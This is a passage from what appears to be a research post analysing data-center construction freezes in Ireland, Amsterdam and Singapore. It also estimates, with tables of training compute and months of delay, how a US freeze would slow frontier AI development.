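Irish data centers' electricity use rose by 1,261 GWh in the first full year after the direction, the largest yearly increase on record. A CSO statistician quoted in Echo Live's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022* said existing data centers were using more electricity and new ones were joining the grid. Growth then slowed sharply but had not stopped by the end of 2025. In four years, data centers' average draw rose from about 460 to 875 MW, and they accounted for about four-fifths of the growth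 in Ireland's electricity use.

The slowdown gives a rough idea of how much growth the freeze prevented. Data centers' consumption rose 22 percent a year from 2015 to 2021. At that rate, it would have reached about 8,800 GWh in 2025, but the actual figure was 13 percent lower. If the faster growth of 2019 to 2021 is the baseline, the shortfall is 26 percent. Neither estimate isolates the effect of the freeze, because a shortage of grid capacity would have blocked some projects even without the direction.

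The Irish figures do not show where rejected developers went. Europe's other main hubs for data traffic are Frankfurt, London, Paris and Amsterdam, according to Amsterdam's city government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026). Amsterdam was imposing its own limits.

In December 2025, Ireland's regulator, the CRU, replaced the 2021 direction with what it presented as an update that gives data centers clarity on grid connections. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) notes that the decision applies to all new applications. For data centers above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts), the criteria include new power generation on or near the site that can run on demand. Developers must also arrange new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of the site's yearly demand, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026).

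Under Ireland's new policy, the generators at a new data center must also supply the wider market, and grid companies must consider whether the area is short of power (The Irish Times, *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market*, 2025). O'Neill and Loughrey, in *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, describe this as a structured replacement for a "moratorium style approach". Developers can build again, but they have to build or pay for power plants too, so the first sites under the policy will probably take years to open.

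### Amsterdam's pause, limits and ban

In July 2019 Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers while they prepared a policy, according to Computable's *Amsterdam beperkte groei datacenters mogelijk* (2020). In December 2020 Amsterdam's council replaced the pause with a limit on growth. Data centers could add 67 MW of connection capacity a year, up to 670 MVA by 2030, if they built in four designated areas and met rules on energy, water and waste heat.

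That limit was far above past growth. According to the local grid company, data centers in the city had contracts for 60 MW of power in 2010 and 150 MW in 2024, an average increase of about 6 MW a year. The limit allowed about ten times as much. The comparison is inexact, because a data center's connection is often larger than its contract, and the local company's figures probably omit sites connected directly to the national high-voltage grid. Even so, the limit probably did little to slow growth.

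Amsterdam tightened its policy in November 2023, when the council barred expansions and put new applications on hold. Projects already in preparation could alone add about 350 MVA, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vestigingsbeleid datacenters Amsterdam 2020* (2023), and the city proposed to make that the new maximum. So even the stricter policy left room for more than twice the power that data centers had under contract in 2024.

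On June 12, 2025, Amsterdam's council made the restriction permanent by adopting a zoning plan (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Vaststellen van het bestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam*, 2025). The plan bans new and expanded data centers with more than 2,000 square meters of floor space and more than 5 MVA of connection capacity. The city can make exceptions for projects in the four areas if the developer applied or began formal talks before December 28, 2023. The cutoff date does not apply to Weesp, a town that merged with Amsterdam in 2022. Computable reported in April 2025 that the city executive wants no other new data centers through 2035.

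Since 2022, the Dutch national government has separately restricted data centers of more than 10 hectares and 70 MW to two locations in the north, Groningen and Hollands Kroon. It made the restriction permanent in January 2024. The rule exempts sites that existed or had permission when it took effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch data center market*.

Data centers' peak electricity use within Amsterdam doubled from about 50 MW in 2010 to 100 MW in 2024. Across the Netherlands, where most data centers are around Amsterdam, they used about 2,750 GWh in 2019 and 5,100 GWh in 2024, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands' electricity*. Their use grew 15 to 17 percent a year through 2022, then 4 percent in 2023 and 13 percent in 2024.

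Most of this growth seems to have taken place inside existing buildings. The number of large data centers has stayed at about 45 in recent years, while their electricity use rose 39 percent from 2021 to 2024. Industry figures cited by Gemeente Amsterdam show that the floor space used for servers in the Netherlands grew 18 percent from 2019 to 2023. Electricity use grew 63 percent over the same period, so each square meter used about 39 percent more. The two sources don't count exactly the same sites, but electricity use grew so much faster than floor space that operators must have filled empty space, installed denser equipment, or both.

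There is no good measure of how much demand left Amsterdam. A large cluster of cloud data centers is around Schiphol, outside the city limits, and the largest sites are in the north. In 2024, data centers on Amsterdam's local grid drew about 100 MW at their peak, while data centers nationwide drew an average of 580 MW. The city's ban therefore covers only a small part of the Dutch industry.

The grid may now be a tighter limit than the ban. The province's high-voltage network is full, and in principle no large customer can get a new or bigger connection until around 2032. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government says that grid congestion, nitrogen pollution rules and stricter siting policies leave little room for substantial expansion. It adds that most of the projects announced recently began years ago.

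### How long growth continued

In all three places, data centers kept using more electricity for years after the freeze began.

| Freeze | Began | Growth in electricity use, first full year | Latest available growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2019 | 24% | 12% in 2024, including telecoms |
| Ireland | November 2021 | 31% | 10% in 2025 |
| Amsterdam (Dutch figures) | July 2019 | 16% | 13% in 2024 |

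Ireland is the best guide to the delay before a freeze slows growth, because its freeze had a clear start, lasted four years and has consistent yearly data. Growth stayed near its peak in the first year, fell by a third in the second and halved in the third. The Amsterdam figures are much less informative, because the first pause was soon replaced by a generous limit and most of the country was outside it. Singapore has no consistent data series after 2020.

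Projects that already had permission explain part of the delay. Singapore had approved an unusually large amount of capacity just before its pause, and developers in Ireland could use connection agreements signed before November 2021. The US also has a large pipeline of permitted projects, so a permit freeze there would probably take effect after a similar delay.

Unused capacity at running sites was at least as important. Operators reserve more power than they need at first, because customers fill a building gradually and the operator must be able to meet peaks. In Amsterdam, peak use in 2024 was two-thirds of contracted power, and in Malaysia, where most sites are new, it is about half. A data center can therefore keep increasing its power use for years without further government approval.

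The freezes restricted land, buildings or grid connections, so operators could still install newer servers in existing data centers. Computing capacity therefore probably grew faster than electricity use.

### Signs that the freezes did limit supply

The freezes had an effect, although capacity kept growing. In Singapore, new approvals fell by about three-quarters. Approvals on state land averaged more than 150 MW a year in the five years to early 2021, even though that period includes part of the pause. The country's two tenders allocated 280 MW in the seven years after 2019, an average of 40 MW a year.

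Companies wanted more capacity than they got. Both tenders drew about 20 proposals or more for four places, although bidders may have sought scarce capacity they didn't need. Amsterdam reports that after it adopted its 2020 policy, no building plans appeared beyond those it already knew about. A loose limit may have discouraged developers because they expected a stricter one.

Evidence on prices is thinner. Building a data center in Singapore cost $14.53 per watt in 2025, second only to Tokyo, according to JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*. The article separately attributes technology companies' interest in places like Johor to scarce land, strict planning controls and environmental rules. But construction might have been expensive in Singapore even without a pause. Rents and vacancy rates would be a better test of whether the pause made capacity scarce.

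A freeze can also delay new capacity long after it ends. Singapore's pause officially lasted three years, but Equinix expects to open the data center it won the right to build in the first tender only at the end of 2026. That is more than four years after the pause ended and about seven after it began. Any freeze on new approvals would probably cause a similar delay after it ended. Ireland's new policy could also cause one.

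### Why a US freeze on AI sites would be different

The three freezes mostly covered cloud sites and colocation sites, where many companies rent space for their own servers. Most of these sites were small by today's standards. When bans of that period were imposed, a data center needed 10 to 25 MW, according to a Gartner analyst in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). Singapore's entire data-center capacity of 1.4 GW is only slightly more than OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, can draw.

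A frontier AI site probably has much less unused capacity than a colocation site, because one or two tenants usually lease the whole campus and want to fill each building with expensive chips as soon as it has power. The gradual filling of existing sites, which sustained growth in Ireland and the Netherlands, would therefore add less in the United States. Growth after a US freeze would depend more on unfinished projects. A stop-work freeze would halt those too, so growth in power at AI sites could slow within months, which did not happen in Singapore, Dublin or Amsterdam.

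Ireland's data centers almost doubled their electricity use in four years. That seems fast for a country that had stopped making most new connection offers, but it is much slower than the yearly doubling in the power needed to train a frontier model. If a US freeze slowed AI sites to Ireland's growth in its first year under the freeze, their power would still rise by 31 percent in a year, but frontier developers would immediately notice the shortfall from the usual doubling.

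Many cloud services need to be near their users, as an Equinix manager told Koh about demand in Singapore, and companies moved to Johor partly because it is close enough to serve the city. Training does not need to be near users, so developers could more easily move it to another country, provided they could get the chips there.

A national freeze in the United States, however, would displace far more capacity than Singapore's did. The US sites already under construction in late 2025 would need at least 19 gigawatts. All of Malaysia's data centers together drew 1.1 gigawatts in April 2026, after one of the fastest buildouts in the world. Even if that doubled every year, Malaysia would need more than four years to reach 19 gigawatts, and the export ban in the Sanders bill would restrict its supply of American chips. Singapore could turn developers away knowing that they would find room in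 Malaysia, but no single neighbor of the United States could offer enough room for the largest American projects for years.

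## Estimating the combined effect

The figures for American chips and sites allow a rough estimate of how much frontier training a US freeze would prevent, which the records from Singapore, Ireland and Amsterdam can't provide. The gains from different substitutes overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. For example, a leased crypto mine is often already a data center under construction, and a chip installed in a new hall can't also replace an old chip.

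### One developer's fleet

Suppose a freeze begins now, in December 2026, and the leading developer has 7 million H100-equivalents, about what forecasts implied for OpenAI at the end of the year. At 1,210 per megawatt, the figure for GB200s, they draw 5.8 GW of IT power. Suppose also that the developer uses a quarter of them for its largest run, which lasts 90 days and uses 8-bit arithmetic at 35 percent utilization. By the training-compute equation, that run uses 9.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The developer could do a run of this size, but no one is known to have done one, and it is about twice what the fivefold trend implies for the largest run today.

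The next table gives the IT power the developer would have at the end of each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 7.5–12 GW | 9.5–18 GW | 13–30 GW |
| Permit freeze | 7.5–12 GW | 9.5–18 GW | 11–30 GW |
| New-start freeze | 7.5–12 GW | 7.5–12 GW | 7.5–12 GW |
| Stop-work freeze | 5.8 GW | 5.8 GW | 5.8 GW |

In the low case without a freeze, US data centers reach 118 GW in 2030, as BloombergNEF forecasts. If AI uses just over half of that, US AI capacity grows from 26 to about 60 GW. The developer keeps its present share. The high case starts from OpenAI's plans for 2027, when the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. That could mean 12 GW. The developer then keeps gaining share until it has half of US AI capacity in 2030.

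A freeze on new starts changes nothing in the first year, because sites that open by then are already under construction. After that, the developer's power stays flat, at levels in the low and high cases that roughly match what builders have under way. The low case adds about 30 percent, which is what AI's likely half of the national construction total would add to running AI capacity. The high case reaches 12 GW, about what OpenAI has now plus all its unfinished Stargate sites. Some of those sites will not open until 2028 or 2029, so the high case overstates the developer's power at first. Under a permit freeze, the low case loses half of the growth after the second year, as campuses run out of approvals for later phases.

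Capacity per megawatt rises as in the earlier example of a 100 MW site that starts with GB200s. New hardware replaces a quarter of the original hardware each year in the low case and half in the high case. A fleet that grows through new halls ends up with a similar mix of old and new chips, so these rates cover both replacement and expansion without counting the gain from better chips twice. For a stop-work freeze, the low case assumes that the law bans chip replacement, and the high case assumes the narrow reading of "upgrading", which allows it.

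The pipeline includes crypto mines with AI leases. It excludes uncommitted mines, but these could add only about a tenth to national AI capacity.

### The largest run after one, two and four years

The table gives the developer's largest training run in units of 10²⁷ FLOP, starting from 9.4. Effective compute also counts gains in algorithmic efficiency from December 2026 onward. In the high case, efficiency triples every year whatever happens to hardware. In the low case, efficiency depends on the total research compute the developer has used to date, at a rate that would triple efficiency each year if research compute quadrupled each year. If the fleet does not grow, efficiency in this case rises 2-fold in one year, 2.9-fold in two and 4.4-fold in four.

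| | Year | Physical, low | Physical, high | Effective, low | Effective, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 1 | 18 | 37 | 42 | 110 |
| | 2 | 34 | 99 | 150 | 890 |
| | 4 | 110 | 320 | 1,400 | 26,000 |
| Permit freeze | 1 | 18 | 37 | 42 | 110 |
| | 2 | 34 | 99 | 150 | 890 |
| | 4 | 89 | 320 | 1,100 | 26,000 |
| New-start freeze | 1 | 18 | 37 | 42 | 110 |
| | 2 | 27 | 66 | 110 | 590 |
| | 4 | 61 | 130 | 610 | 10,000 |
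| Stop-work freeze | 1 | 9.4 | 18 | 19 | 54 |
| | 2 | 9.4 | 32 | 27 | 290 |
| | 4 | 9.4 | 62 | 42 | 5,100 |

A stop-work freeze cuts the largest training run to about half of what it would have been after one year, about 30 percent after two, and between 9 and 19 percent after four. A new-start freeze has no effect in the first year but cuts it to between 40 and 58 percent after four. A permit freeze has almost no effect.

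The physical compute used in the training run stops growing only under a stop-work freeze that also bans chip replacement. Even then, effective compute more than quadruples in four years.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from that strictest freeze after four years and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Largest run, 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4 |
| Operators replace half their chips each year | 62 |
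| Operators replace a quarter each year | 47 |
| The run takes all research compute (half the fleet) for 180 days | 38 |
| The developer doubles its fleet by renting other companies' chips | 19 |
| Utilization is 50 percent instead of 35 | 13 |
| The run has to fit in OpenAI's Abilene campus | 5.4 |
| The run uses 16-bit arithmetic | 4.7 |

Over four years, physical compute depends most on what counts as "upgrading." In the first two years, reallocation matters more, because replacing chips raises capacity only 1.9- to 3.4-fold by the end of that period, while a longer run on more of the fleet gives a fourfold gain immediately. Under the strictest freeze, a developer could use that gain to match the ordinary run it would have made after one or two years without a freeze. However, it would have to suspend most other research for six months, and it could not repeat the increase.

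At the extreme, this developer could use its whole fleet for nine months, which would give a training run of about 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is roughly the cap it would face under the strictest freeze.

The rate of algorithmic progress affects effective compute more than any other factor. After four years under the strictest freeze, algorithmic efficiency would be 4.4 times its starting level if progress depended on research compute, and 81 times if efficiency kept tripling every year.

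### Would growth slow anyway?

A freeze removes only the growth in computing power that developers would otherwise have had, so its effect depends on whether construction is the tightest limit on that growth. The fivefold annual trend is too high a baseline for a long freeze. From the same starting point, the trend would bring the largest training run to 47 × 10²⁷ FLOP after one year, 240 × 10²⁷ after two and 5,900 × 10²⁷ after four. Even the high case without a freeze reaches only 37 × 10²⁷, 99 × 10²⁷ and 320 × 10²⁷. Training for longer on a larger share of the fleet could keep the largest run on the trend for two years, but not for four.

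In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI predicted a similar slowdown because larger investments take longer. A developer can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, while buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A very large data center or power plant takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore adds about a year of delay. If a simple extrapolation put a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030, these delays would move it to about 2035. Investors also prefer to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate. Epoch AI expected training runs to keep growing fivefold for another year or two as developers devoted more of their chips to them.

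The expected slowdown in the growth of computing capacity has not appeared yet. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, and forecasts implied similar growth in 2026. Much of the delay Epoch AI described is the time it takes to build data centers and power plants. A construction freeze would lengthen that delay, so the delay is a poor reason to think a freeze would make no difference. Only the wait for chip factories is a limit separate from this construction.

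Money may become an obstacle too. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. But an August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. At $38 billion per gigawatt for buildings and hardware, one developer would need to invest about $920 billion over four years in the high case without a freeze. The low case would take about $270 billion.

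The supply of AI chips depends on spending, and the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending about 70 percent a year. AI chips also become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. According to Epoch AI, this suggests that the world's computing capacity will grow two- to threefold a year. Once OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer grow faster than the industry by gaining share, sustaining a fourfold annual increase in computing power would require total AI spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

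For the next two years, construction and power still look like the tightest limits. Chip production is growing fast, and developers have money for more sites than they can open. Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data-center projects and found that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. Companies could install chips abroad wherever power was available soonest, as far as the federal bill's export ban allowed.

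In later years, finance and chip supply are more likely to limit growth, in which case a freeze would prevent less of it. In the low case, the developer's largest training run after one year without a freeze is 18 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under a stop-work freeze, the developer could match that by replacing half its chips, if the law allowed it.

### From lost compute to lost time

Some people who want AI to slow down still argue against a moratorium. They point out that existing data centers would keep running and that companies would spend their money on research using existing hardware, or on power supplies for when construction resumed. Even a year-long freeze might then delay frontier capabilities by only a few months.

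The estimate above can test this. The next table shows how many months the developer would be behind the same case without a freeze.

| | Physical: year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Effective: year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit freeze | 0 | 0 | 0–4 | 0 | 0 | 0–2 |
| New-start freeze | 0 | 4–5 | 12–19 | 0 | 2–3 | 6–9 |
| Stop-work freeze | 6–12 | 13–24 | 30–48 | 4–6 | 7–16 | 12–36 |

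The argument holds up well for a one-year freeze. The strictest version of the freeze would put the developer four to six months behind in effective compute. A one-year freeze on new construction starts would have no effect while it lasted, but sites that would have been started that year would open late, so the developer would fall behind a year or more after the freeze ended.

But effective compute is not the same as capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) try to link the two in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They use METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

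In the researchers' model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as researchers spend more compute on experiments. Both time horizon and compute have grown at steady rates, which implies that the two rates are proportional. If compute growth halves, time horizon growth eventually halves too. The researchers then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

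Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts, although the gains leveled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They do not consider two families decisive evidence. The larger weakness is that the model treats compute as the only limit on research, which rules out AI systems speeding up progress on fixed hardware.

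Under a stop-work freeze that allowed fast chip replacement, the developer's computing capacity would grow 6.6-fold in four years, compared with 34-fold in the high case without a freeze, or about half as much growth on a logarithmic scale. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, time horizon follows compute, so the developer would be about 30 months behind after four years, the same as its lag in physical compute. The table's lag in effective compute is only 12 months because it is based on algorithms improving at the old rate regardless of compute. If the freeze also banned chip replacement, progress would eventually stop according to their formula, but experiments on existing chips would keep producing improvements for years before then.

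### When the freeze starts

A halt's start date could matter as much as its length. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled how AI comes to automate AI research. In an informal run of the model from earlier in 2026, stopping the growth of training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delayed the full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 delayed full automation by only about a year, because most of the necessary compute and research was already in place by then.

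The group now expects automation much sooner, having changed its forecast after METR's findings on the acceleration at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI, will likely arrive during 2027. If the forecast is right, a freeze that began now would resemble the run with the later start. New-start and permit freezes would do almost nothing before such an AI arrived, and even a stop-work freeze would have only months to take effect.

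### Why a six-week delay can cost only days

The smallest published estimate of delay is for a pause in pretraining, not in data-center construction. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of two to three days in dangerous capabilities as a result. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

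The estimated delay is only two to three days because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and AI systems can keep running experiments, and its chips remain available for other work. When pretraining starts, it can use what they have learned. The estimate doesn't apply to a construction freeze, because a freeze would reduce the supply of chips. Every training run could still start on time, but the developer would have fewer chips for training, experiments and AI systems that do research, and the shortage would grow each year.

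*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the same six weeks "very substantial". He was comparing the delay with the few months that usually separate American developers. Six weeks can erase much of one company's lead while hardly changing when the industry reaches a given capability.

The AI Futures Project's model gives longer delays for policies that restrict research itself. Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate how much this proposal would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

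Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. Their example company spends 64 percent. They estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

| Measure | What it restricts | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement | The start of one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Lifland |
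| 14-day wait | Use of each new model in AI research | 2–5 weeks | Lifland; Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | The same | About 4 months to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap | Compute for capabilities research | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |
| Slower spending growth | All research and training compute | 4–7 years to month-long tasks | Whitfill and colleagues |

These delays refer to different milestones, so they are not directly comparable. The cap proposed by Larsen and Dean is the closest to a freeze, because it reduces compute for both experiments and training. It would immediately cut their example company's compute to about a quarter. A stop-work freeze would take more than two years to leave the developer with about a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have.

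### A long freeze compounds

The loss from a freeze grows faster than the length of the freeze, which is the best reply to the argument that a freeze would set a developer back only months. In the low case, the strictest stop-work freeze sets the developer back six months in effective compute if it lasts one year, and 36 months if it lasts four. Each year adds more because the developer loses another year of hardware growth and also finds fewer algorithmic improvements with the hardware it has.

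Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this second effect in which software progress is proportional to research labor, from people or AI, raised to the power 0.55, times research compute raised to the power 0.45. If labor stays the same, halving compute slows software progress by 27 percent, which is roughly the effect a stop-work freeze would have after one year. After four years, the developer would have 9 to 19 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had, and software progress would be half to two-thirds slower.

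After accounting for growth in research compute, Tadepalli also calculates that AI assistance explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of about 80 percent. If so, restricting compute would slow research more than METR's estimate suggests. More AI labor could still make up part of the loss. By the same formula, offsetting a halving of compute would take about 1.8 times as much research labor. But AI labor also runs on chips, so it would compete with experiments for the same supply.

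### What happens when the freeze ends

A freeze could also create what researchers call an overhang, in which progress held back during the freeze arrives all at once when it ends. Progress might instead resume at its old rate, so that the delay lasts, or developers might quickly catch up to where they would have been. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* predicts an outcome between these two.

OpenAI's pretraining loss may have fallen so suddenly in 2026 because the company applied two years of delayed improvements at once, which would make it an example of catching up.

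*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises the same worry about OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining. Companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they were not allowed to use, and any company that broke the limit could improve its models very quickly. The discoveries could also leak to competitors.

Ending a construction freeze should produce a smaller jump than ending a limit on training. Once a training limit ends, a developer can reassign chips that are already running, which takes days, but after a construction freeze, builders still have to finish the data centers. Sites that a stop-work freeze had halted near completion could open within months, while those where construction had not begun would take two years or more. Developers would already be using most algorithms found during the freeze, since nothing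 would have stopped them from training with them, except for methods that work only at a scale the freeze had put out of reach.

Chip supply is the main uncertainty. If Nvidia and its customers stockpiled new hardware during a freeze, they could fill each data hall as soon as it was finished. Recovery would be slower if chipmakers cut production for lack of buyers, because they would need time to expand again.

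Even a large jump would not necessarily make a freeze harmful. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang is bad only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. That depends largely on whether governments and safety researchers use the time well. A government could reduce the jump by lifting the restriction gradually, for example by limiting how many gigawatts of new AI capacity could open each year.
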